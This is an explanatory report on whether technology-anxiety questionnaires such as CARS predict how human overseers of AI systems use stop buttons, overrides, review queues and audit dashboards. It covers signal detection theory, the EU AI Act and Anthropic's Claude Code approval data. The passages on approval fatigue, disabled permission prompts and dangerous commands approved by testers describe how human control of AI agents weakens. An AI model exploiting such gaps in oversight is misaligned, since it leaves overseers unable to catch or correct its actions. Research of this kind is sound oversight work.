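# Whether technology-anxiety scales predict how human overseers of AI systems use their intervention tools

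## Human overseers, their tools and the question about anxiety

Human overseers of an AI system are assigned to monitor it and intervene to reduce the risk of harm. They act through intervention tools, which are controls and displays such as stop buttons, override functions, review queues and audit dashboards. Psychologists have measured fear of computers since the 1980s, most often with the Computer Anxiety Rating Scale (CARS), a 19-item questionnaire, and have linked that fear to avoidance. Technology anxiety is the same unease about any digital technology. If anxious people avoid computers, an employer or a regulator might hope to use anxiety scores to predict which overseers will leave their tools unused, switch them off or use them wrongly. The question is whether the scores predict this behavior, and how much of any effect remains once overseers are trained and paid.

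An alert flagged one of oncology nurse Melissa Beebe's patients at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Beebe was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. She needed a physician's approval to override the alert, and she believed she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, which exposed him to some risk of infection, and the test came back negative. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, retells the case from The Wall Street Journal and includes the hospital's reply that the protocol is a recommendation and that nurses face no discipline for an override unless it blatantly breaches standards of care.

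By contrast, Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, did not follow a similar alert. His patient had dangerously low blood pressure, and the sepsis protocol called for intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and warned that the fluids could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard them ordered a drug instead, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*.

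Temperament might explain why one nurse complied and the other did not, but so might the rules at the two hospitals, the visible catheter, or a doctor within earshot. Beebe told the Journal that she was not "demonizing technology". She also told Scientific American that when she and other nurses questioned a wearable sensor at her hospital, she felt that people saw them as opposed to technology. The hospital dropped the sensor after a pilot because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Colleagues can apparently mistake a professional objection for fear, which is a good reason to measure both anxiety and behaviour rather than rely on impressions.

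### Who oversees, and at what distance

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as "deliberate human activity" intended to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a given job. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to designate overseers and train them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that they are typically experts in the field where the AI works or people with special training in spotting AI failures. Neither group is a random sample of the public, and most people who fill in anxiety questionnaires are not overseers.

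An overseer may also be a user, as when a radiologist reads scans with an AI tool and corrects its report. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of correction real-time oversight, in which a person watches single outputs and can halt, change or override them before harm occurs. In systemic oversight, a person looks at many cases together. For example, a developer notices that a model's accuracy is drifting and retrains it. In compliance oversight, someone enforces regulations and contracts, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to demand retraining. There is little reason to expect anxiety to affect a radiologist, who has seconds or minutes to act, in the same way as a compliance officer, who may have weeks.

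### Four tools

A stop button halts the whole system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a factory robot that helps a worker with assembly. Software can be stopped in a similar way, as when a clinical lead suspends an AI tool across a department. Even a simple stop button can go unused. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how running systems come to a halt, recounts the death of Steven McCluskey, who fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. His shirt tightened around his throat, and for more than twenty minutes riders passed him without pressing the marked button beside them. The riders were not overseers, because they had no assigned duty, but they needed no expertise or permission to press the button. Perez also describes the opposite failure, in which someone presses the button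 needlessly and injures people on the escalator.

An override replaces or rejects one output while the system keeps running. Sterz and colleagues think this power may be enough for overseeing an AI tool that assesses university applications, provided the overseer can also report problems to the supplier. Spanish police can override VioGén, an algorithm that scores a domestic violence victim's risk of being attacked again.

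A review queue holds AI outputs or proposed actions until a person approves or rejects them. Specialists use such queues to check borderline cases. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, gives programmers a form of the queue with one request at a time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent originally asked for approval by default before running commands or changing files, and that people developed "approval fatigue" as they clicked through the requests.

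An audit dashboard summarises how the system has behaved over many cases. In a hospital, a clinical safety officer might read one to see whether false alarms are rising. The dashboard can't stop anything by itself, so its value depends on someone opening it, understanding the trend and then using another tool to intervene.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires such tools for "high-risk" systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. Overseers must also have a stop button, or something equivalent, that halts the system in a safe state (Article 14(4)(e)). Perez points out that the provision does not specify who may press the button, when they may press it, or what counts as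 a safe state.

The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It doesn't mention the opposite risk, that overseers may intervene too readily. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions an overseer's temperament.

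As of December 2026, the Article 14 duty does not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing on the timetable updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The delay also affects researchers, because Article 26 will require deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Until that duty applies, records of what overseers do depend largely on what companies choose to keep and publish.

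### Turning "avoid, disable or misuse" into counts

To test the question, researchers need behaviour they can count. Under-use means not using an intervention tool when the situation calls for it. Over-use means using one when the AI system is working properly. Disabling means switching off an oversight function, such as alerts or approval prompts, not the AI system itself. The table gives possible counts for each tool.

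| Tool | Under-use | Over-use | Disabling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button | Share of faulty episodes with no stop | Stops per hour of sound operation | Hours with the warning alarm off |
| Override | Share of faulty outputs accepted | Share of sound outputs rejected | Share of overseers who hide warnings |
| Review queue | Share of items approved unread; share of faulty items approved | Share of sound items rejected | Share of sessions with approval prompts off |
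| Audit dashboard | Scheduled log-ins missed | Escalations that uncover no fault | Share of overseers who mute alerts |

These counts exclude the raw rate of intervention, which is hard to interpret without knowing how often the AI was wrong. Spanish police accept VioGén's scores about 95 per cent of the time, officials told The New York Times in *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (2024). Of the women the algorithm scored as low risk, 14 per cent reported further harm. These figures don't show whether police overrode the scores too rarely, because they don't reveal which accepted scores were wrong. A low-risk score can be reasonable on the evidence available even if an attack follows.

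Whether overseers intervene also depends on whether they are allowed to. In a National Nurses United survey of 1,042 nurses, 24 per cent said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Becker's Hospital Review reports that only 17 per cent of that group said they could override the algorithm, while 34 per cent needed a physician's or supervisor's permission and 31 per cent were not allowed to override it. We can't learn anything about a nurse in the last group from an override count of zero. The same applies to what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. In Perez's analysis of 1,213 incidents of AI harm, coded by two language models, roughly 80 per cent involved no stop, and where a stop was possible but absent, legal authority or technical capacity was missing.

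Researchers can measure under-use of intervention tools more reliably by planting a known fault. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably harmless, so that figure alone is little evidence of under-use. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the results to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, and the testers might have taken more care with their own code.

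The company's usage data also show how often people disable the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and 62 per cent of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Disabling is too common to come only from a fearful minority, and most of it presumably comes from people who are comfortable with the software and tired of the interruptions.

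Under-use and over-use, as defined above, describe how people treat the tools for controlling automation, and can be confused with older terms for how people treat the automation itself. In a 1997 paper that shaped research on how people work with machines, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for neglect of it. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, gloss "disuse" as under-use. An overseer who trusts a faulty AI and never presses stop is misusing the automation in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, by over-relying on it, but under-using the stop button. Parasuraman and Riley also warned that large individual differences make automation use hard to predict, and an anxiety scale is an attempt to measure one such difference.

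### Telling faults from sound outputs

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task with four possible outcomes. The overseer gathers cues that something may be wrong and intervenes once the evidence seems strong enough.

| | AI faulty | AI sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer intervenes** | Hit | False alarm (over-use) |
| **Overseer does not intervene** | Miss (under-use) | Correct restraint |

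Signal detection theory separates two reasons why people land in different cells. Sensitivity is how well a person tells faulty outputs from sound ones. The criterion is how much evidence the person requires before intervening. A low criterion produces more hits and also more false alarms, while higher sensitivity allows more hits without more false alarms. In the standard model, with H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

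sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means guessing. A positive c means a reluctance to intervene.

Anthropic's figures illustrate the arithmetic only roughly, because the hit rate comes from the paid testers and the false-alarm rate from ordinary users. H is 0.136. Users reject 3 per cent of everyday prompts, which gives an F of 0.03 if those prompts were harmless. Then d′ is about 0.8 and c about 1.5, which indicates weak discrimination and great reluctance to refuse. A person with the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion would catch about 65 per cent of the dangerous commands but also refuse about 35 per cent of the safe ones, which no programmer would tolerate for long. When faults are rare, a high criterion is often sensible, unless a miss does far more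 harm than a false alarm.

The false-alarm column is also the easiest for studies to leave out. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent over a session could mean that tired testers stopped reading, which lowers sensitivity, or that they kept reading but became more permissive, which raises the criterion. Hits alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Anxiety might likewise take up attention that an overseer needs to notice faults, or it might shift the point at which the overseer feels ready to act, and the remedies would differ.

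### What it means for a score to predict behaviour

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together across people. It runs from −1 to +1, and zero means no straight-line relation. Each person's two scores are converted to distances from their group averages, in standard deviations, and multiplied together, and r is the average of these products. The square of r is the share of variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.3, which is respectable in psychology, accounts for 9 per cent of the variation.

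Predictive validity is narrower. It is how well a test score forecasts later behaviour that researchers measure separately from the test. A survey that asks people both whether computers make them nervous and whether they would press a stop button can't establish predictive validity, because both answers come from the same person in the same mood. Researchers have to log or observe the behaviour, and they need enough instances of it from each person. Each of Anthropic's testers encountered only one dangerous command, so each person's record is a single refusal or approval. Luck plays a large part in a record that short, so even a trait that mattered would forecast it poorly.

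The question has three competing answers. The first is that anxious overseers intervene too little because they avoid the tools as anxious people avoid computers, which lowers both their hits and their false alarms. The second is that they intervene too much because they distrust the AI and reject or stop it on slight evidence. The third is that who intervenes depends more on authority, workload and tool design than on the person, so an anxiety score adds little to the prediction.

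## What the anxiety scales measure

The first two answers predict opposite behaviour from an anxious overseer. Which is more plausible depends on what the overseer is anxious about, and technology-anxiety questionnaires differ a good deal in which anxieties they measure.

### Building and scoring CARS

Heinssen, Glass and Knight published CARS in 1987, in work that also included an observed computer session. In *Cognitive Factors in Computer Anxiety*, Glass and Knight (1988) write that earlier researchers had inferred computer anxiety from heart rate and blood pressure, or had asked about attitudes to computers in general. When the three psychologists surveyed students, 32 per cent of undergraduates and 55 per cent of adult education students said they felt intimidated by computers, and half of the undergraduates were interested in a workshop to reduce the feeling. CARS suited this clinical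 setting and registered change in a study of therapy for computer-anxious people. It was not intended to predict how trained staff would use a safety control.

Glass and Knight borrowed their theory from research on test anxiety. They held that computer anxiety depends on what people tell themselves while they work, what those thoughts mean to them, their skills, and what happens as a result, including errors and a racing heart. The anxious person mainly fears performing badly, and can have this fear without doubting the machine.

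Respondents rate 19 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The scorer reverses the ratings for positive statements by subtracting them from 6, then adds up all 19. Totals therefore run from 19 to 95, though the University of Salford's *Computer Anxiety Rating Scale* page wrongly gives the maximum as 99. Some confusion about the scale began with its creators. In 1988 Glass and Knight described CARS as a 20-item inventory with totals from 20 to 100. Many later researchers have also used 20 items, so readers need to know how many items a study used to interpret its totals.

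Suppose an invented overseer answers five statements, paraphrased here from a modified version of CARS.

| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| I feel apprehensive about using computers | 2 | 2 |
| I am scared of destroying information by hitting the wrong key | 5 | 5 |
| I am confident that I can learn computer skills (positive) | 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| I look forward to using a computer at work (positive) | 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
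| I dislike working with machines that are smarter than I am | 4 | 4 |

The overseer is comfortable with computers in general, terrified of one kind of mistake, and resentful of clever machines. The overseer's score is 16 on a range from 5 to 25, just above the neutral point of 15, which looks like the score of a mildly anxious person.

### Low scores, and one fear that stands out

*An Examination Of The Factor Structure Of The Computer Anxiety Rating Scale*, by Havelka and Beasley, reports results from 331 business students at a large university in the American Midwest who completed a modified 20-item version of the scale. Their totals ranged from 20 to 96, with a mean of 42.1 and a standard deviation of 10.8. More than 90 per cent scored below 60, the neutral point on 20 items.

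For comparison, Havelka and Beasley cite earlier means of 43.58 for introductory psychology students in the original 1987 work and 35.82 for the MBA students whom Chu and Spires tested in 1991. Havelka and Beasley conclude that anxiety among undergraduates has been low and fairly stable. The comparison is loose, though. If the 1987 students answered 19 statements, they averaged 2.29 points per statement, against 2.10 for the later business students, a larger drop than in the totals. Glass and Knight's 135 students averaged 46.80, or 2.34 per statement.

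"High" computer anxiety is also relative. Glass and Knight drew their high-anxiety group at random from the top third of scorers, and that group averaged 57.38, a little below neutral. The low-anxiety group averaged 33.43. So the typical "computer-anxious" student in this research was more anxious than classmates but did not, on balance, agree with the fearful statements.

Overseers probably score even lower. Havelka and Beasley found less anxiety among students majoring in information systems. Students with more than five years of computer experience also scored lower on general anxiety and were more confident about learning. An employer who set a cut-off at the neutral point would flag almost nobody.

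The CARS statement about destroying a large amount of information by hitting the wrong key drew the most fear, averaging 2.86, and had the widest spread of answers. It is also the statement in the questionnaire closest to fear of a stop button, where a single press likewise has a large effect that may be hard to undo. But the statement describes a mistake, whereas an overseer who stops a system normally does so deliberately.

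On the neighbouring statements, the students averaged only 2.08 for hesitating to use a computer for fear of making mistakes they could not correct, and 1.99 for having avoided computers because they are intimidating. They evidently found it easier to imagine a disaster than to recall holding back for fear of one. These averages are self-reported, but they give some reason to doubt that fear of a bad keystroke leads directly to avoidance.

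### Four factors in one total

Havelka and Beasley used factor analysis, which groups statements whose answers rise and fall together, to see whether CARS measures one thing. They found four groups.

| Factor | Statements | Variance explained | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General anxiety about using computers | 8 | 22.4% | Apprehension about using computers |
| Confidence in learning about computers | 4 | 15.4% | Confidence in learning computer skills |
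| Motivation to learn about computers | 3 | 12.7% | Belief that understanding computers raises productivity |
| Power and control of computers | 2 | 7.0% | Fear of becoming dependent on computers |

The other three statements fitted no factor well, and the four factors together account for 57.5 per cent of the variation in answers. The exact number of factors deserves little weight. Havelka and Beasley kept every factor that explained more variation than a single statement would, a rule that tends to produce too many. Chu and Spires had found five, while *Computer anxiety* (Powell, 2013), a review of 276 articles, describes the original scale as having two, anxiety and confidence. In all three accounts, CARS measures more than fear.

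Group differences also vary by factor. Men and women in the sample did not differ significantly in their total scores, but women scored higher on general anxiety, including the statement about the wrong key. Older students scored higher than younger ones only on power and control, a difference that also does not show in the totals.

How can a questionnaire with several factors still count as reliable? Psychologists usually judge reliability by Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the items vary together:

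α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

where k is the number of items. If the items were unrelated, the variance of the total would equal the sum of the item variances and alpha would be zero. The more the items rise and fall together, the closer alpha comes to 1. In Havelka and Beasley's figures the 20 item variances add up to 16.6 and the variance of the total is 117.5, so alpha works out at about 0.90, which is high. But with 20 items, an alpha of 0.90 requires an average correlation between items of only about 0.3. A long questionnaire can reach it while mixing fear, confidence and interest.

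### Statements that may not measure anxiety

Chu and Spires doubted that statements about the appeal of learning about computers necessarily reflect anxiety. A person can find computers dull without fearing them. Havelka and Beasley similarly thought that the power-and-control statements might express a negative attitude or general uneasiness more than anxiety about using computers.

Another problem is that the confidence statements come close to measuring self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can carry out a given task. If overseers with high CARS totals used their tools less, it might be because they doubted their skills, in which case practice would help more than reassurance. Scores are also related to experience and interest. Glass and Knight's high scorers had done fewer things with computers than the low scorers and were less interested in mechanical work.

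CARS also includes the statement that the respondent has avoided computers because they are unfamiliar and intimidating, so using CARS to predict avoidance is partly circular.

CARS covers only one kind of situation, but it measures something closer to trait anxiety (a lasting tendency) than to state anxiety (what a person feels at a given moment). Glass and Knight's high scorers averaged 41.0 on a general trait anxiety questionnaire, compared with 36.1 for the low scorers. The two groups did not differ reliably in test anxiety. An overseer with a low CARS score could still panic when an alarm sounds.

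### What replaced CARS, and what did not

CARS is clearly dated. Havelka and Beasley note that modified versions include statements about interpreting printouts and learning a programming language, and that questions about privacy or online security are missing. Powell still found that from 2005 to 2009 researchers used CARS more than twice as often as any other computer anxiety scale.

*User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003) reused four CARS statements, and Powell counted seven articles from 2005 to 2009 that cited this short version. The four statements cover apprehension, losing information by pressing the wrong key, making mistakes that cannot be corrected, and intimidation. All of them concern the act of using a system, so the short version measures that fear more purely than the full CARS does.

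In *Measurement of tech anxiety in older and younger adults*, Steelman and Tislar (2019) instead wrote a new questionnaire, the Tech Anxiety Rating Scale, and gave it to 108 older adults and 150 college students along with six other surveys. The new statements focus on worry and negative self-talk, and leave out the statements about confidence and skill that make CARS a less clear measure of anxiety. After analysing the answers, they cut the 26 statements to 18 and identified four themes: negative self-talk and new tasks, safety and security, the consequences of one's actions, and judgement from others. The last theme seems especially relevant to oversight, because an overseer who rejects an alert in front of colleagues may fear their opinion more than the technology itself.

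Researchers usually use "technophobia" to mean something broader than anxiety. Hogan's *Technophobia Amongst Older Adults in Ireland* adopts Rosen, Sears and Weil's 1992 definition, which covers anxiety as well as negative attitudes to computers or their effect on society, and self-critical thoughts while using them. Khasawneh's more recent Technophobia Scale also measures the broader idea. Its original 16 items covered five dimensions: techno-paranoia, techno-fear, techno-anxiety, "cybernetic revolt" and avoidance of communication devices. The Chinese version has 13 items on techno-anxiety, techno-paranoia and privacy.

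Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Technophobia and Its Associated Factors Among Registered Nurses in China*, gave that version to 1,559 nurses at two hospitals. The nurses' median score was 26 on a scale from 13 to 65. The lower quartile was 13, the minimum, so at least a quarter of the nurses strongly disagreed with every statement.

The lower quartile, median and upper quartile were 13, 26 and 39, exactly the totals for answering 1, 2 or 3 to all 13 items. Alpha was 0.984, higher than the Chinese version's earlier 0.911. Many nurses may have given the same answer to every item on the online form, either because the statements seemed alike to them or because they were in a hurry. Technophobia was also higher among nurses who slept badly and lower among those who were satisfied with their jobs, with correlations of about 0.25 in absolute value, so some of what the scale measured may be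 fatigue or discontent with work.

Other researchers prefer a narrow measure. *Generative AI acceptance and professional autonomy development among Chinese university physical education teachers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured technology anxiety in 1,020 people with ten items that formed a single factor. A typical item is "I feel apprehensive about using new technologies". Scores on a scale like this are less likely than CARS scores to mix fear with boredom or lack of confidence, but the scale isn't designed to measure fears about what AI might do.

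The AI Anxiety Scale (Wang and Wang, 2019) is meant to cover both. Its 21 items, rated from 1 to 7, form four subscales: learning to use AI, job replacement, AI configuration (unease about humanlike machines) and sociotechnical blindness (fears that AI will be misused or get out of control). Sivenas (2025), in *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education*, gave the learning and job-replacement subscales to 109 Greek 16-year-olds after lessons with the chatbot. Anxiety about learning averaged 3.09, below the midpoint of 4, and anxiety about job replacement averaged 4.07. (The means for the three job-replacement items average 4.29, so one of the figures must be wrong, but job replacement scores higher either way.) Only one of those three items is about AI replacing humans, while the other two are about people becoming dependent or lazy.

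Anxiety and attitudes were almost unrelated in this group, with a correlation of −0.05. Pupils who had used ChatGPT before liked AI more than the others did, but they were not significantly less anxious about it. These results are evidence against treating a favourable attitude as a sign of low anxiety. However, the pupils' average anxiety is a poor guide to the average among overseers, and Sivenas left out the sociotechnical subscale, which would interest oversight researchers most.

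### Reliable but not compatible

Chua, Chen and Wong reviewed the early research statistically in *Computer Anxiety and its Correlates* (1999). They concluded, as quoted by Havelka and Beasley, that computer anxiety scales are "generally reliable, but not compatible". Each scale gives consistent results, but scores from different scales aren't interchangeable.

Anxiety scales that share a name can still differ. Hogan's 160 older adults completed a "Computer Anxiety Rating Scale Form C", which is a different questionnaire from the one by Heinssen and colleagues. Hogan's respondents rated how nervous each of 20 situations would make them, instead of agreeing or disagreeing with statements about themselves. Comparing totals from the two questionnaires would therefore mean comparing answers to different questions.

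Scores on CARS and the newer Tech Anxiety Rating Scale correlated modestly, at 0.50, across the full sample of older adults and students who took both. Three-quarters of the variation in one score was therefore unexplained by the other, although part of that must come from measurement error. Tech Anxiety Rating Scale scores rose with general anxiety, while CARS scores showed no such link in the full sample.

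The choice of scale can also change a study's conclusion. Hogan compared older computer users with older non-users. Non-users had more negative thoughts about computers and more technophobia overall, but the groups did not differ significantly in computer anxiety.

### Fear of operating and fear of consequences

The existing scales cover both fear of operating a machine and fear of what the machine may do, and this distinction matters most for oversight. People who fear operating a machine expect to press the wrong thing, fail to understand the screen or cause damage they can't repair. Fear of what the machine may do is the expectation that the machine itself will cause harm, even when someone competent is using it.

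| Scale | Fear of operating the machine | Fear of what the machine may do |
|---|---|---|
| Modified CARS | Destroying information with a wrong key; making mistakes that can't be corrected | Becoming dependent and losing reasoning skills; working with machines smarter than oneself |
| Technophobia Scale | Having to use a new phone or computer | Technology changing ways of life and relationships |
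| AI Anxiety Scale | Learning how to use or interact with AI | AI making people lazy or replacing them |

The distinction is older than CARS. Powell describes a 1981 scale by Raub that had separate factors for anxiety about using computers and for computers' negative impact on society. Researchers used it in 17 of the articles Powell reviewed from the 1990s but in only one from the 2000s, partly because some of its questions had become outdated.

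Overseers have to operate their intervention tools, so fear of operating technology could make them avoid the tools or require more evidence before using them. In signal detection theory, requiring more evidence is called a higher criterion. Fear of the technology's consequences could lower the criterion, leading overseers to intervene on less evidence. The same person can have both fears, and might be convinced that a system is dangerous but still be afraid to stop it.

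Only some fears of consequences should have this effect. A radiologist who worries that AI will make doctors lazy has no particular reason to think that today's scan report is wrong. Worry about malfunction is much closer to the overseer's task, but CARS has no statement about it, and it doesn't cover fear of blame either. When Melissa Beebe hesitated to override the sepsis alert, she was worried about discipline, which she could have been even if she were entirely at ease with computers.

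Overseers with different fears can get the same total score. Four statements in the modified CARS concern hitting the wrong key, making mistakes that can't be corrected, depending on computers, and machines that are smarter than oneself. An overseer who answers 5, 5, 1 and 1 and another who answers 1, 1, 5 and 5 both score 12 on these statements, which is the neutral point. But the first is more likely to leave a stop button alone, and the second is more likely to press it too soon.

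The same cancellation can happen across a whole group. Let O be a score for fear of operating and C a score for fear of consequences, both standardised, and let the total be O + C. Let B be the share of outputs that each overseer rejects in a test where everyone sees the same ones. Then

r(total, B) = [r(O, B) + r(C, B)] / √(2 + 2r(O, C))

If one fear, O, correlates with rejections at −0.30 and the other, C, at +0.30, their total has zero correlation with rejections. If C's correlation is only +0.20, and the two fears correlate with each other at 0.30, the total's correlation is −0.10/√2.6, or about −0.06. These values are invented, but they show how a study could find almost no correlation with the total even if both fears have modest, real effects. The total would then predict neither under-use nor over-use.

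A high CARS total mostly reflects unease about using computers and doubt about one's own ability. In Havelka and Beasley's analysis, eight statements concern general anxiety about using computers, seven concern confidence or motivation, and only two concern power and control. If CARS predicts anything about overseers, it should therefore be reluctance to use their intervention tools. A weak or absent link between CARS totals and over-use of the tools would be poor evidence against the second answer, because that answer depends on the fear about power and control, which CARS hardly measures.

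## The case that anxious overseers leave the tools unused

The argument that anxiety leads to under-use draws on the psychologists who first studied computer anxiety. Heinssen, Glass and Knight studied students at computer terminals, Larry Rosen and Michelle Weil studied schoolteachers and students, and Mark Brosnan studied undergraduates who used word processors. They expected anxious people to avoid computers or struggle with them. Rosen said in the Los Angeles Times' *Widespread Consumer Fear of New Technology Found*, "Technophobia is a major predictor of who will use consumer technology." These researchers were writing about people who use computers, so extending their argument to people who supervise an AI system is an inference.

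### How avoidance feeds itself

An overseer who suspects that an AI system is going wrong may see the stop button as a threat, because pressing it could do something irreversible or show colleagues that the overseer has misread the screen. If the overseer decides to wait, the tension drops at once, and that relief makes waiting a little more likely the next time. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement. An overseer who keeps waiting also gets no practice with the button and never finds out whether a stop is as bad as it seems, so self-efficacy stays low and the button stays frightening.

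This loop could be stronger in oversight than in ordinary computer use. A student who avoids the word processor still has an essay to hand in, so avoidance soon causes problems. An overseer who leaves a sound AI output alone faces no such problem, and outputs are usually sound. Suppose an overseer doubts 20 outputs in a month, four of them are faulty, and only one causes harm that anyone notices. If the overseer lets all 20 through, not intervening will bring relief in 19 cases and lead to trouble in only one.

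The evidence is better for some links in the loop than for others. Research on phobias has found that avoidance brings relief, but we can only assume that overseers feel it too when they avoid their tools. The link between anxiety and lack of practice has more support. According to Powell, Bozionelos surveyed 235 British managers and professionals in 1996 and found that those with high computer anxiety were half as likely to train themselves. The link between anxiety and low self-efficacy has the most support. Powell found 28 articles on it, and in almost all of them anxious people had less confidence in their ability to use computers.

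It also matters what the anxious person is afraid of. Thorpe and Brosnan (2007), in *Does computer anxiety reach levels which conform to DSM IV criteria*, compared computer-anxious people with spider phobics and a non-anxious group, 185 people in all. Spider phobics typically expect to scream or become hysterical, whereas the computer-anxious people had worries closer to "I would make a fool of myself". In a second study of 164 people, computer anxiety and avoidance were associated with social, performance and test anxiety. The link with test anxiety is less secure, because Glass and Knight had found no reliable difference in test anxiety between their two groups. But if embarrassment is the main threat, the people watching an overseer may affect them more than the machine does.

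### How worry takes up attention

An overseer who is willing to intervene can still do it badly. In the research on test anxiety that Glass and Knight drew on, anxious people divide their attention between the task and thoughts about themselves. Someone thinking "something always goes wrong when I do this" has less attention left for the alert on the screen, and may miss the fault or notice it too late. Mistakes then add to the worry. Brosnan described this loop to the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, and TD Magazine's *An Anxiety Management Approach to Computerphobia* told workplace trainers about "vicious" cycles of thinking, feeling and acting as early as 1985.

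Avoidance and worry both produce misses but affect false alarms differently. Avoidance raises the criterion (c), while worry lowers sensitivity (d′). The table starts from an invented calm overseer (d′ = 2, c = 0.5) and changes one or both values.

| Overseer | d′ | c | Faulty outputs caught | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 2.0 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Avoidant | 2.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 2% |
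| Worried | 1.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 11% |
| Avoidant and worried | 1.5 | 1.0 | 40% | 4% |

Worried overseers reject more sound outputs than calm ones do. If a study found extra false alarms among anxious overseers, the cause might therefore be distraction rather than distrust of the AI. Avoidant overseers should intervene less often on both sound and faulty outputs, and this pattern would best support the claim that anxious overseers avoid the tools.

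### Where the prediction is strong and where it is weak

The argument is strongest for the stop button. Overseers rarely press it, so they get little practice. They may be unable to undo the consequences, and everyone nearby will know who pressed it. An alarm may also be sounding while they decide, and worry is likely to take up the most attention then. The escalator riders near Boston who walked past a marked stop button would fit this argument, but nobody knows how anxious they were, and bystanders fail to act for many other reasons.

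Overrides vary more than stop buttons do. A radiologist who corrects AI reports alone, many times a day, has plenty of practice and can usually revise a correction. A nurse who rejects an alert in front of a supervisor, perhaps once a month, is in a situation much more like that of the person at the stop button. Whether the prediction holds for an override should therefore depend on how often people use it and who is watching.

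The argument is weakest for review queues, where the overseer answers the same kind of prompt repeatedly, usually in private, so fear has many chances to fade. Queues are also hard to avoid, because unanswered items pile up. An anxious reviewer could still take the less threatening option, which is normally to approve, since a rejection invites questions. But if unfamiliarity were the main problem, reviewers should get better at refusing bad items with practice, and Anthropic's testers instead refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions.

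An audit dashboard is easy to avoid, because a missed log-in may go unnoticed for weeks. It is also not very threatening, since looking at a chart changes nothing. But the charts could put some people off. Glass and Knight's computer-anxious students scored much higher on a mathematics anxiety questionnaire than the others, 108 against 82. Worry should interfere less with this tool, because an overseer who loses track can read the chart again.

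The argument applies least clearly to disabling. Muting an alarm brings immediate relief, so anxious people might do it as a form of avoidance. But muting usually requires opening a settings menu, which they may also want to avoid.

### What happened when anxious people sat down at a computer

Heinssen, Glass and Knight observed participants in a computer session in 1987 and found that anxious participants expected to do worse and felt more anxious. Glass and Knight then ran the experiment that bears most directly on the attention argument, using 59 students from the top and bottom thirds of 135 people who had completed CARS. About four weeks after completing the scale, each student used an Apple II Plus to log on to what was supposedly the university's mainframe and worked through three increasingly difficult tasks that required no knowledge of computers. Towards the end of the first task,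 the program displayed a planned error message and beeped loudly.

The anxious students rated their anxiety at 41 out of 100 just after logging on and 51 after the beep. The other students' ratings were 20 and 22. The beep seems to have raised anxiety more in the anxious students, although Glass and Knight compared the groups at each moment and did not test the change. An overseer's alarm is a similar event, and it comes just when the overseer needs to think clearly.

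The students were also given a list of 40 thoughts and ticked the ones they had just had. The anxious students averaged 1.8 negative thoughts about themselves or the task, against 0.2 in the other group, and 2.4 irrelevant thoughts, against 1.3. Both differences fit the attention argument. But the anxious students also had more thoughts about how to do the task, 5.6 against 4.0. Glass and Knight had not expected this, and suggested that the students had noticed their own anxiety and were trying to refocus on the work. If so, effort can make up for some of the distraction.

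The anxious students took 1,057 seconds to complete the tasks and the others took 721, a 47 per cent difference that just missed statistical significance. The same proportional delay would turn a 20-second decision into a 29-second one, which could matter to an overseer who has to stop a moving robot. The anxious students also made twice as many errors (9.8 against 4.9), but individuals varied so much that chance could easily explain the gap. These differences correspond to correlations of about 0.26 for time and 0.14 for errors. Both are probably too high for students in general, because Glass and Knight left out the middle third, where differences in anxiety are small.

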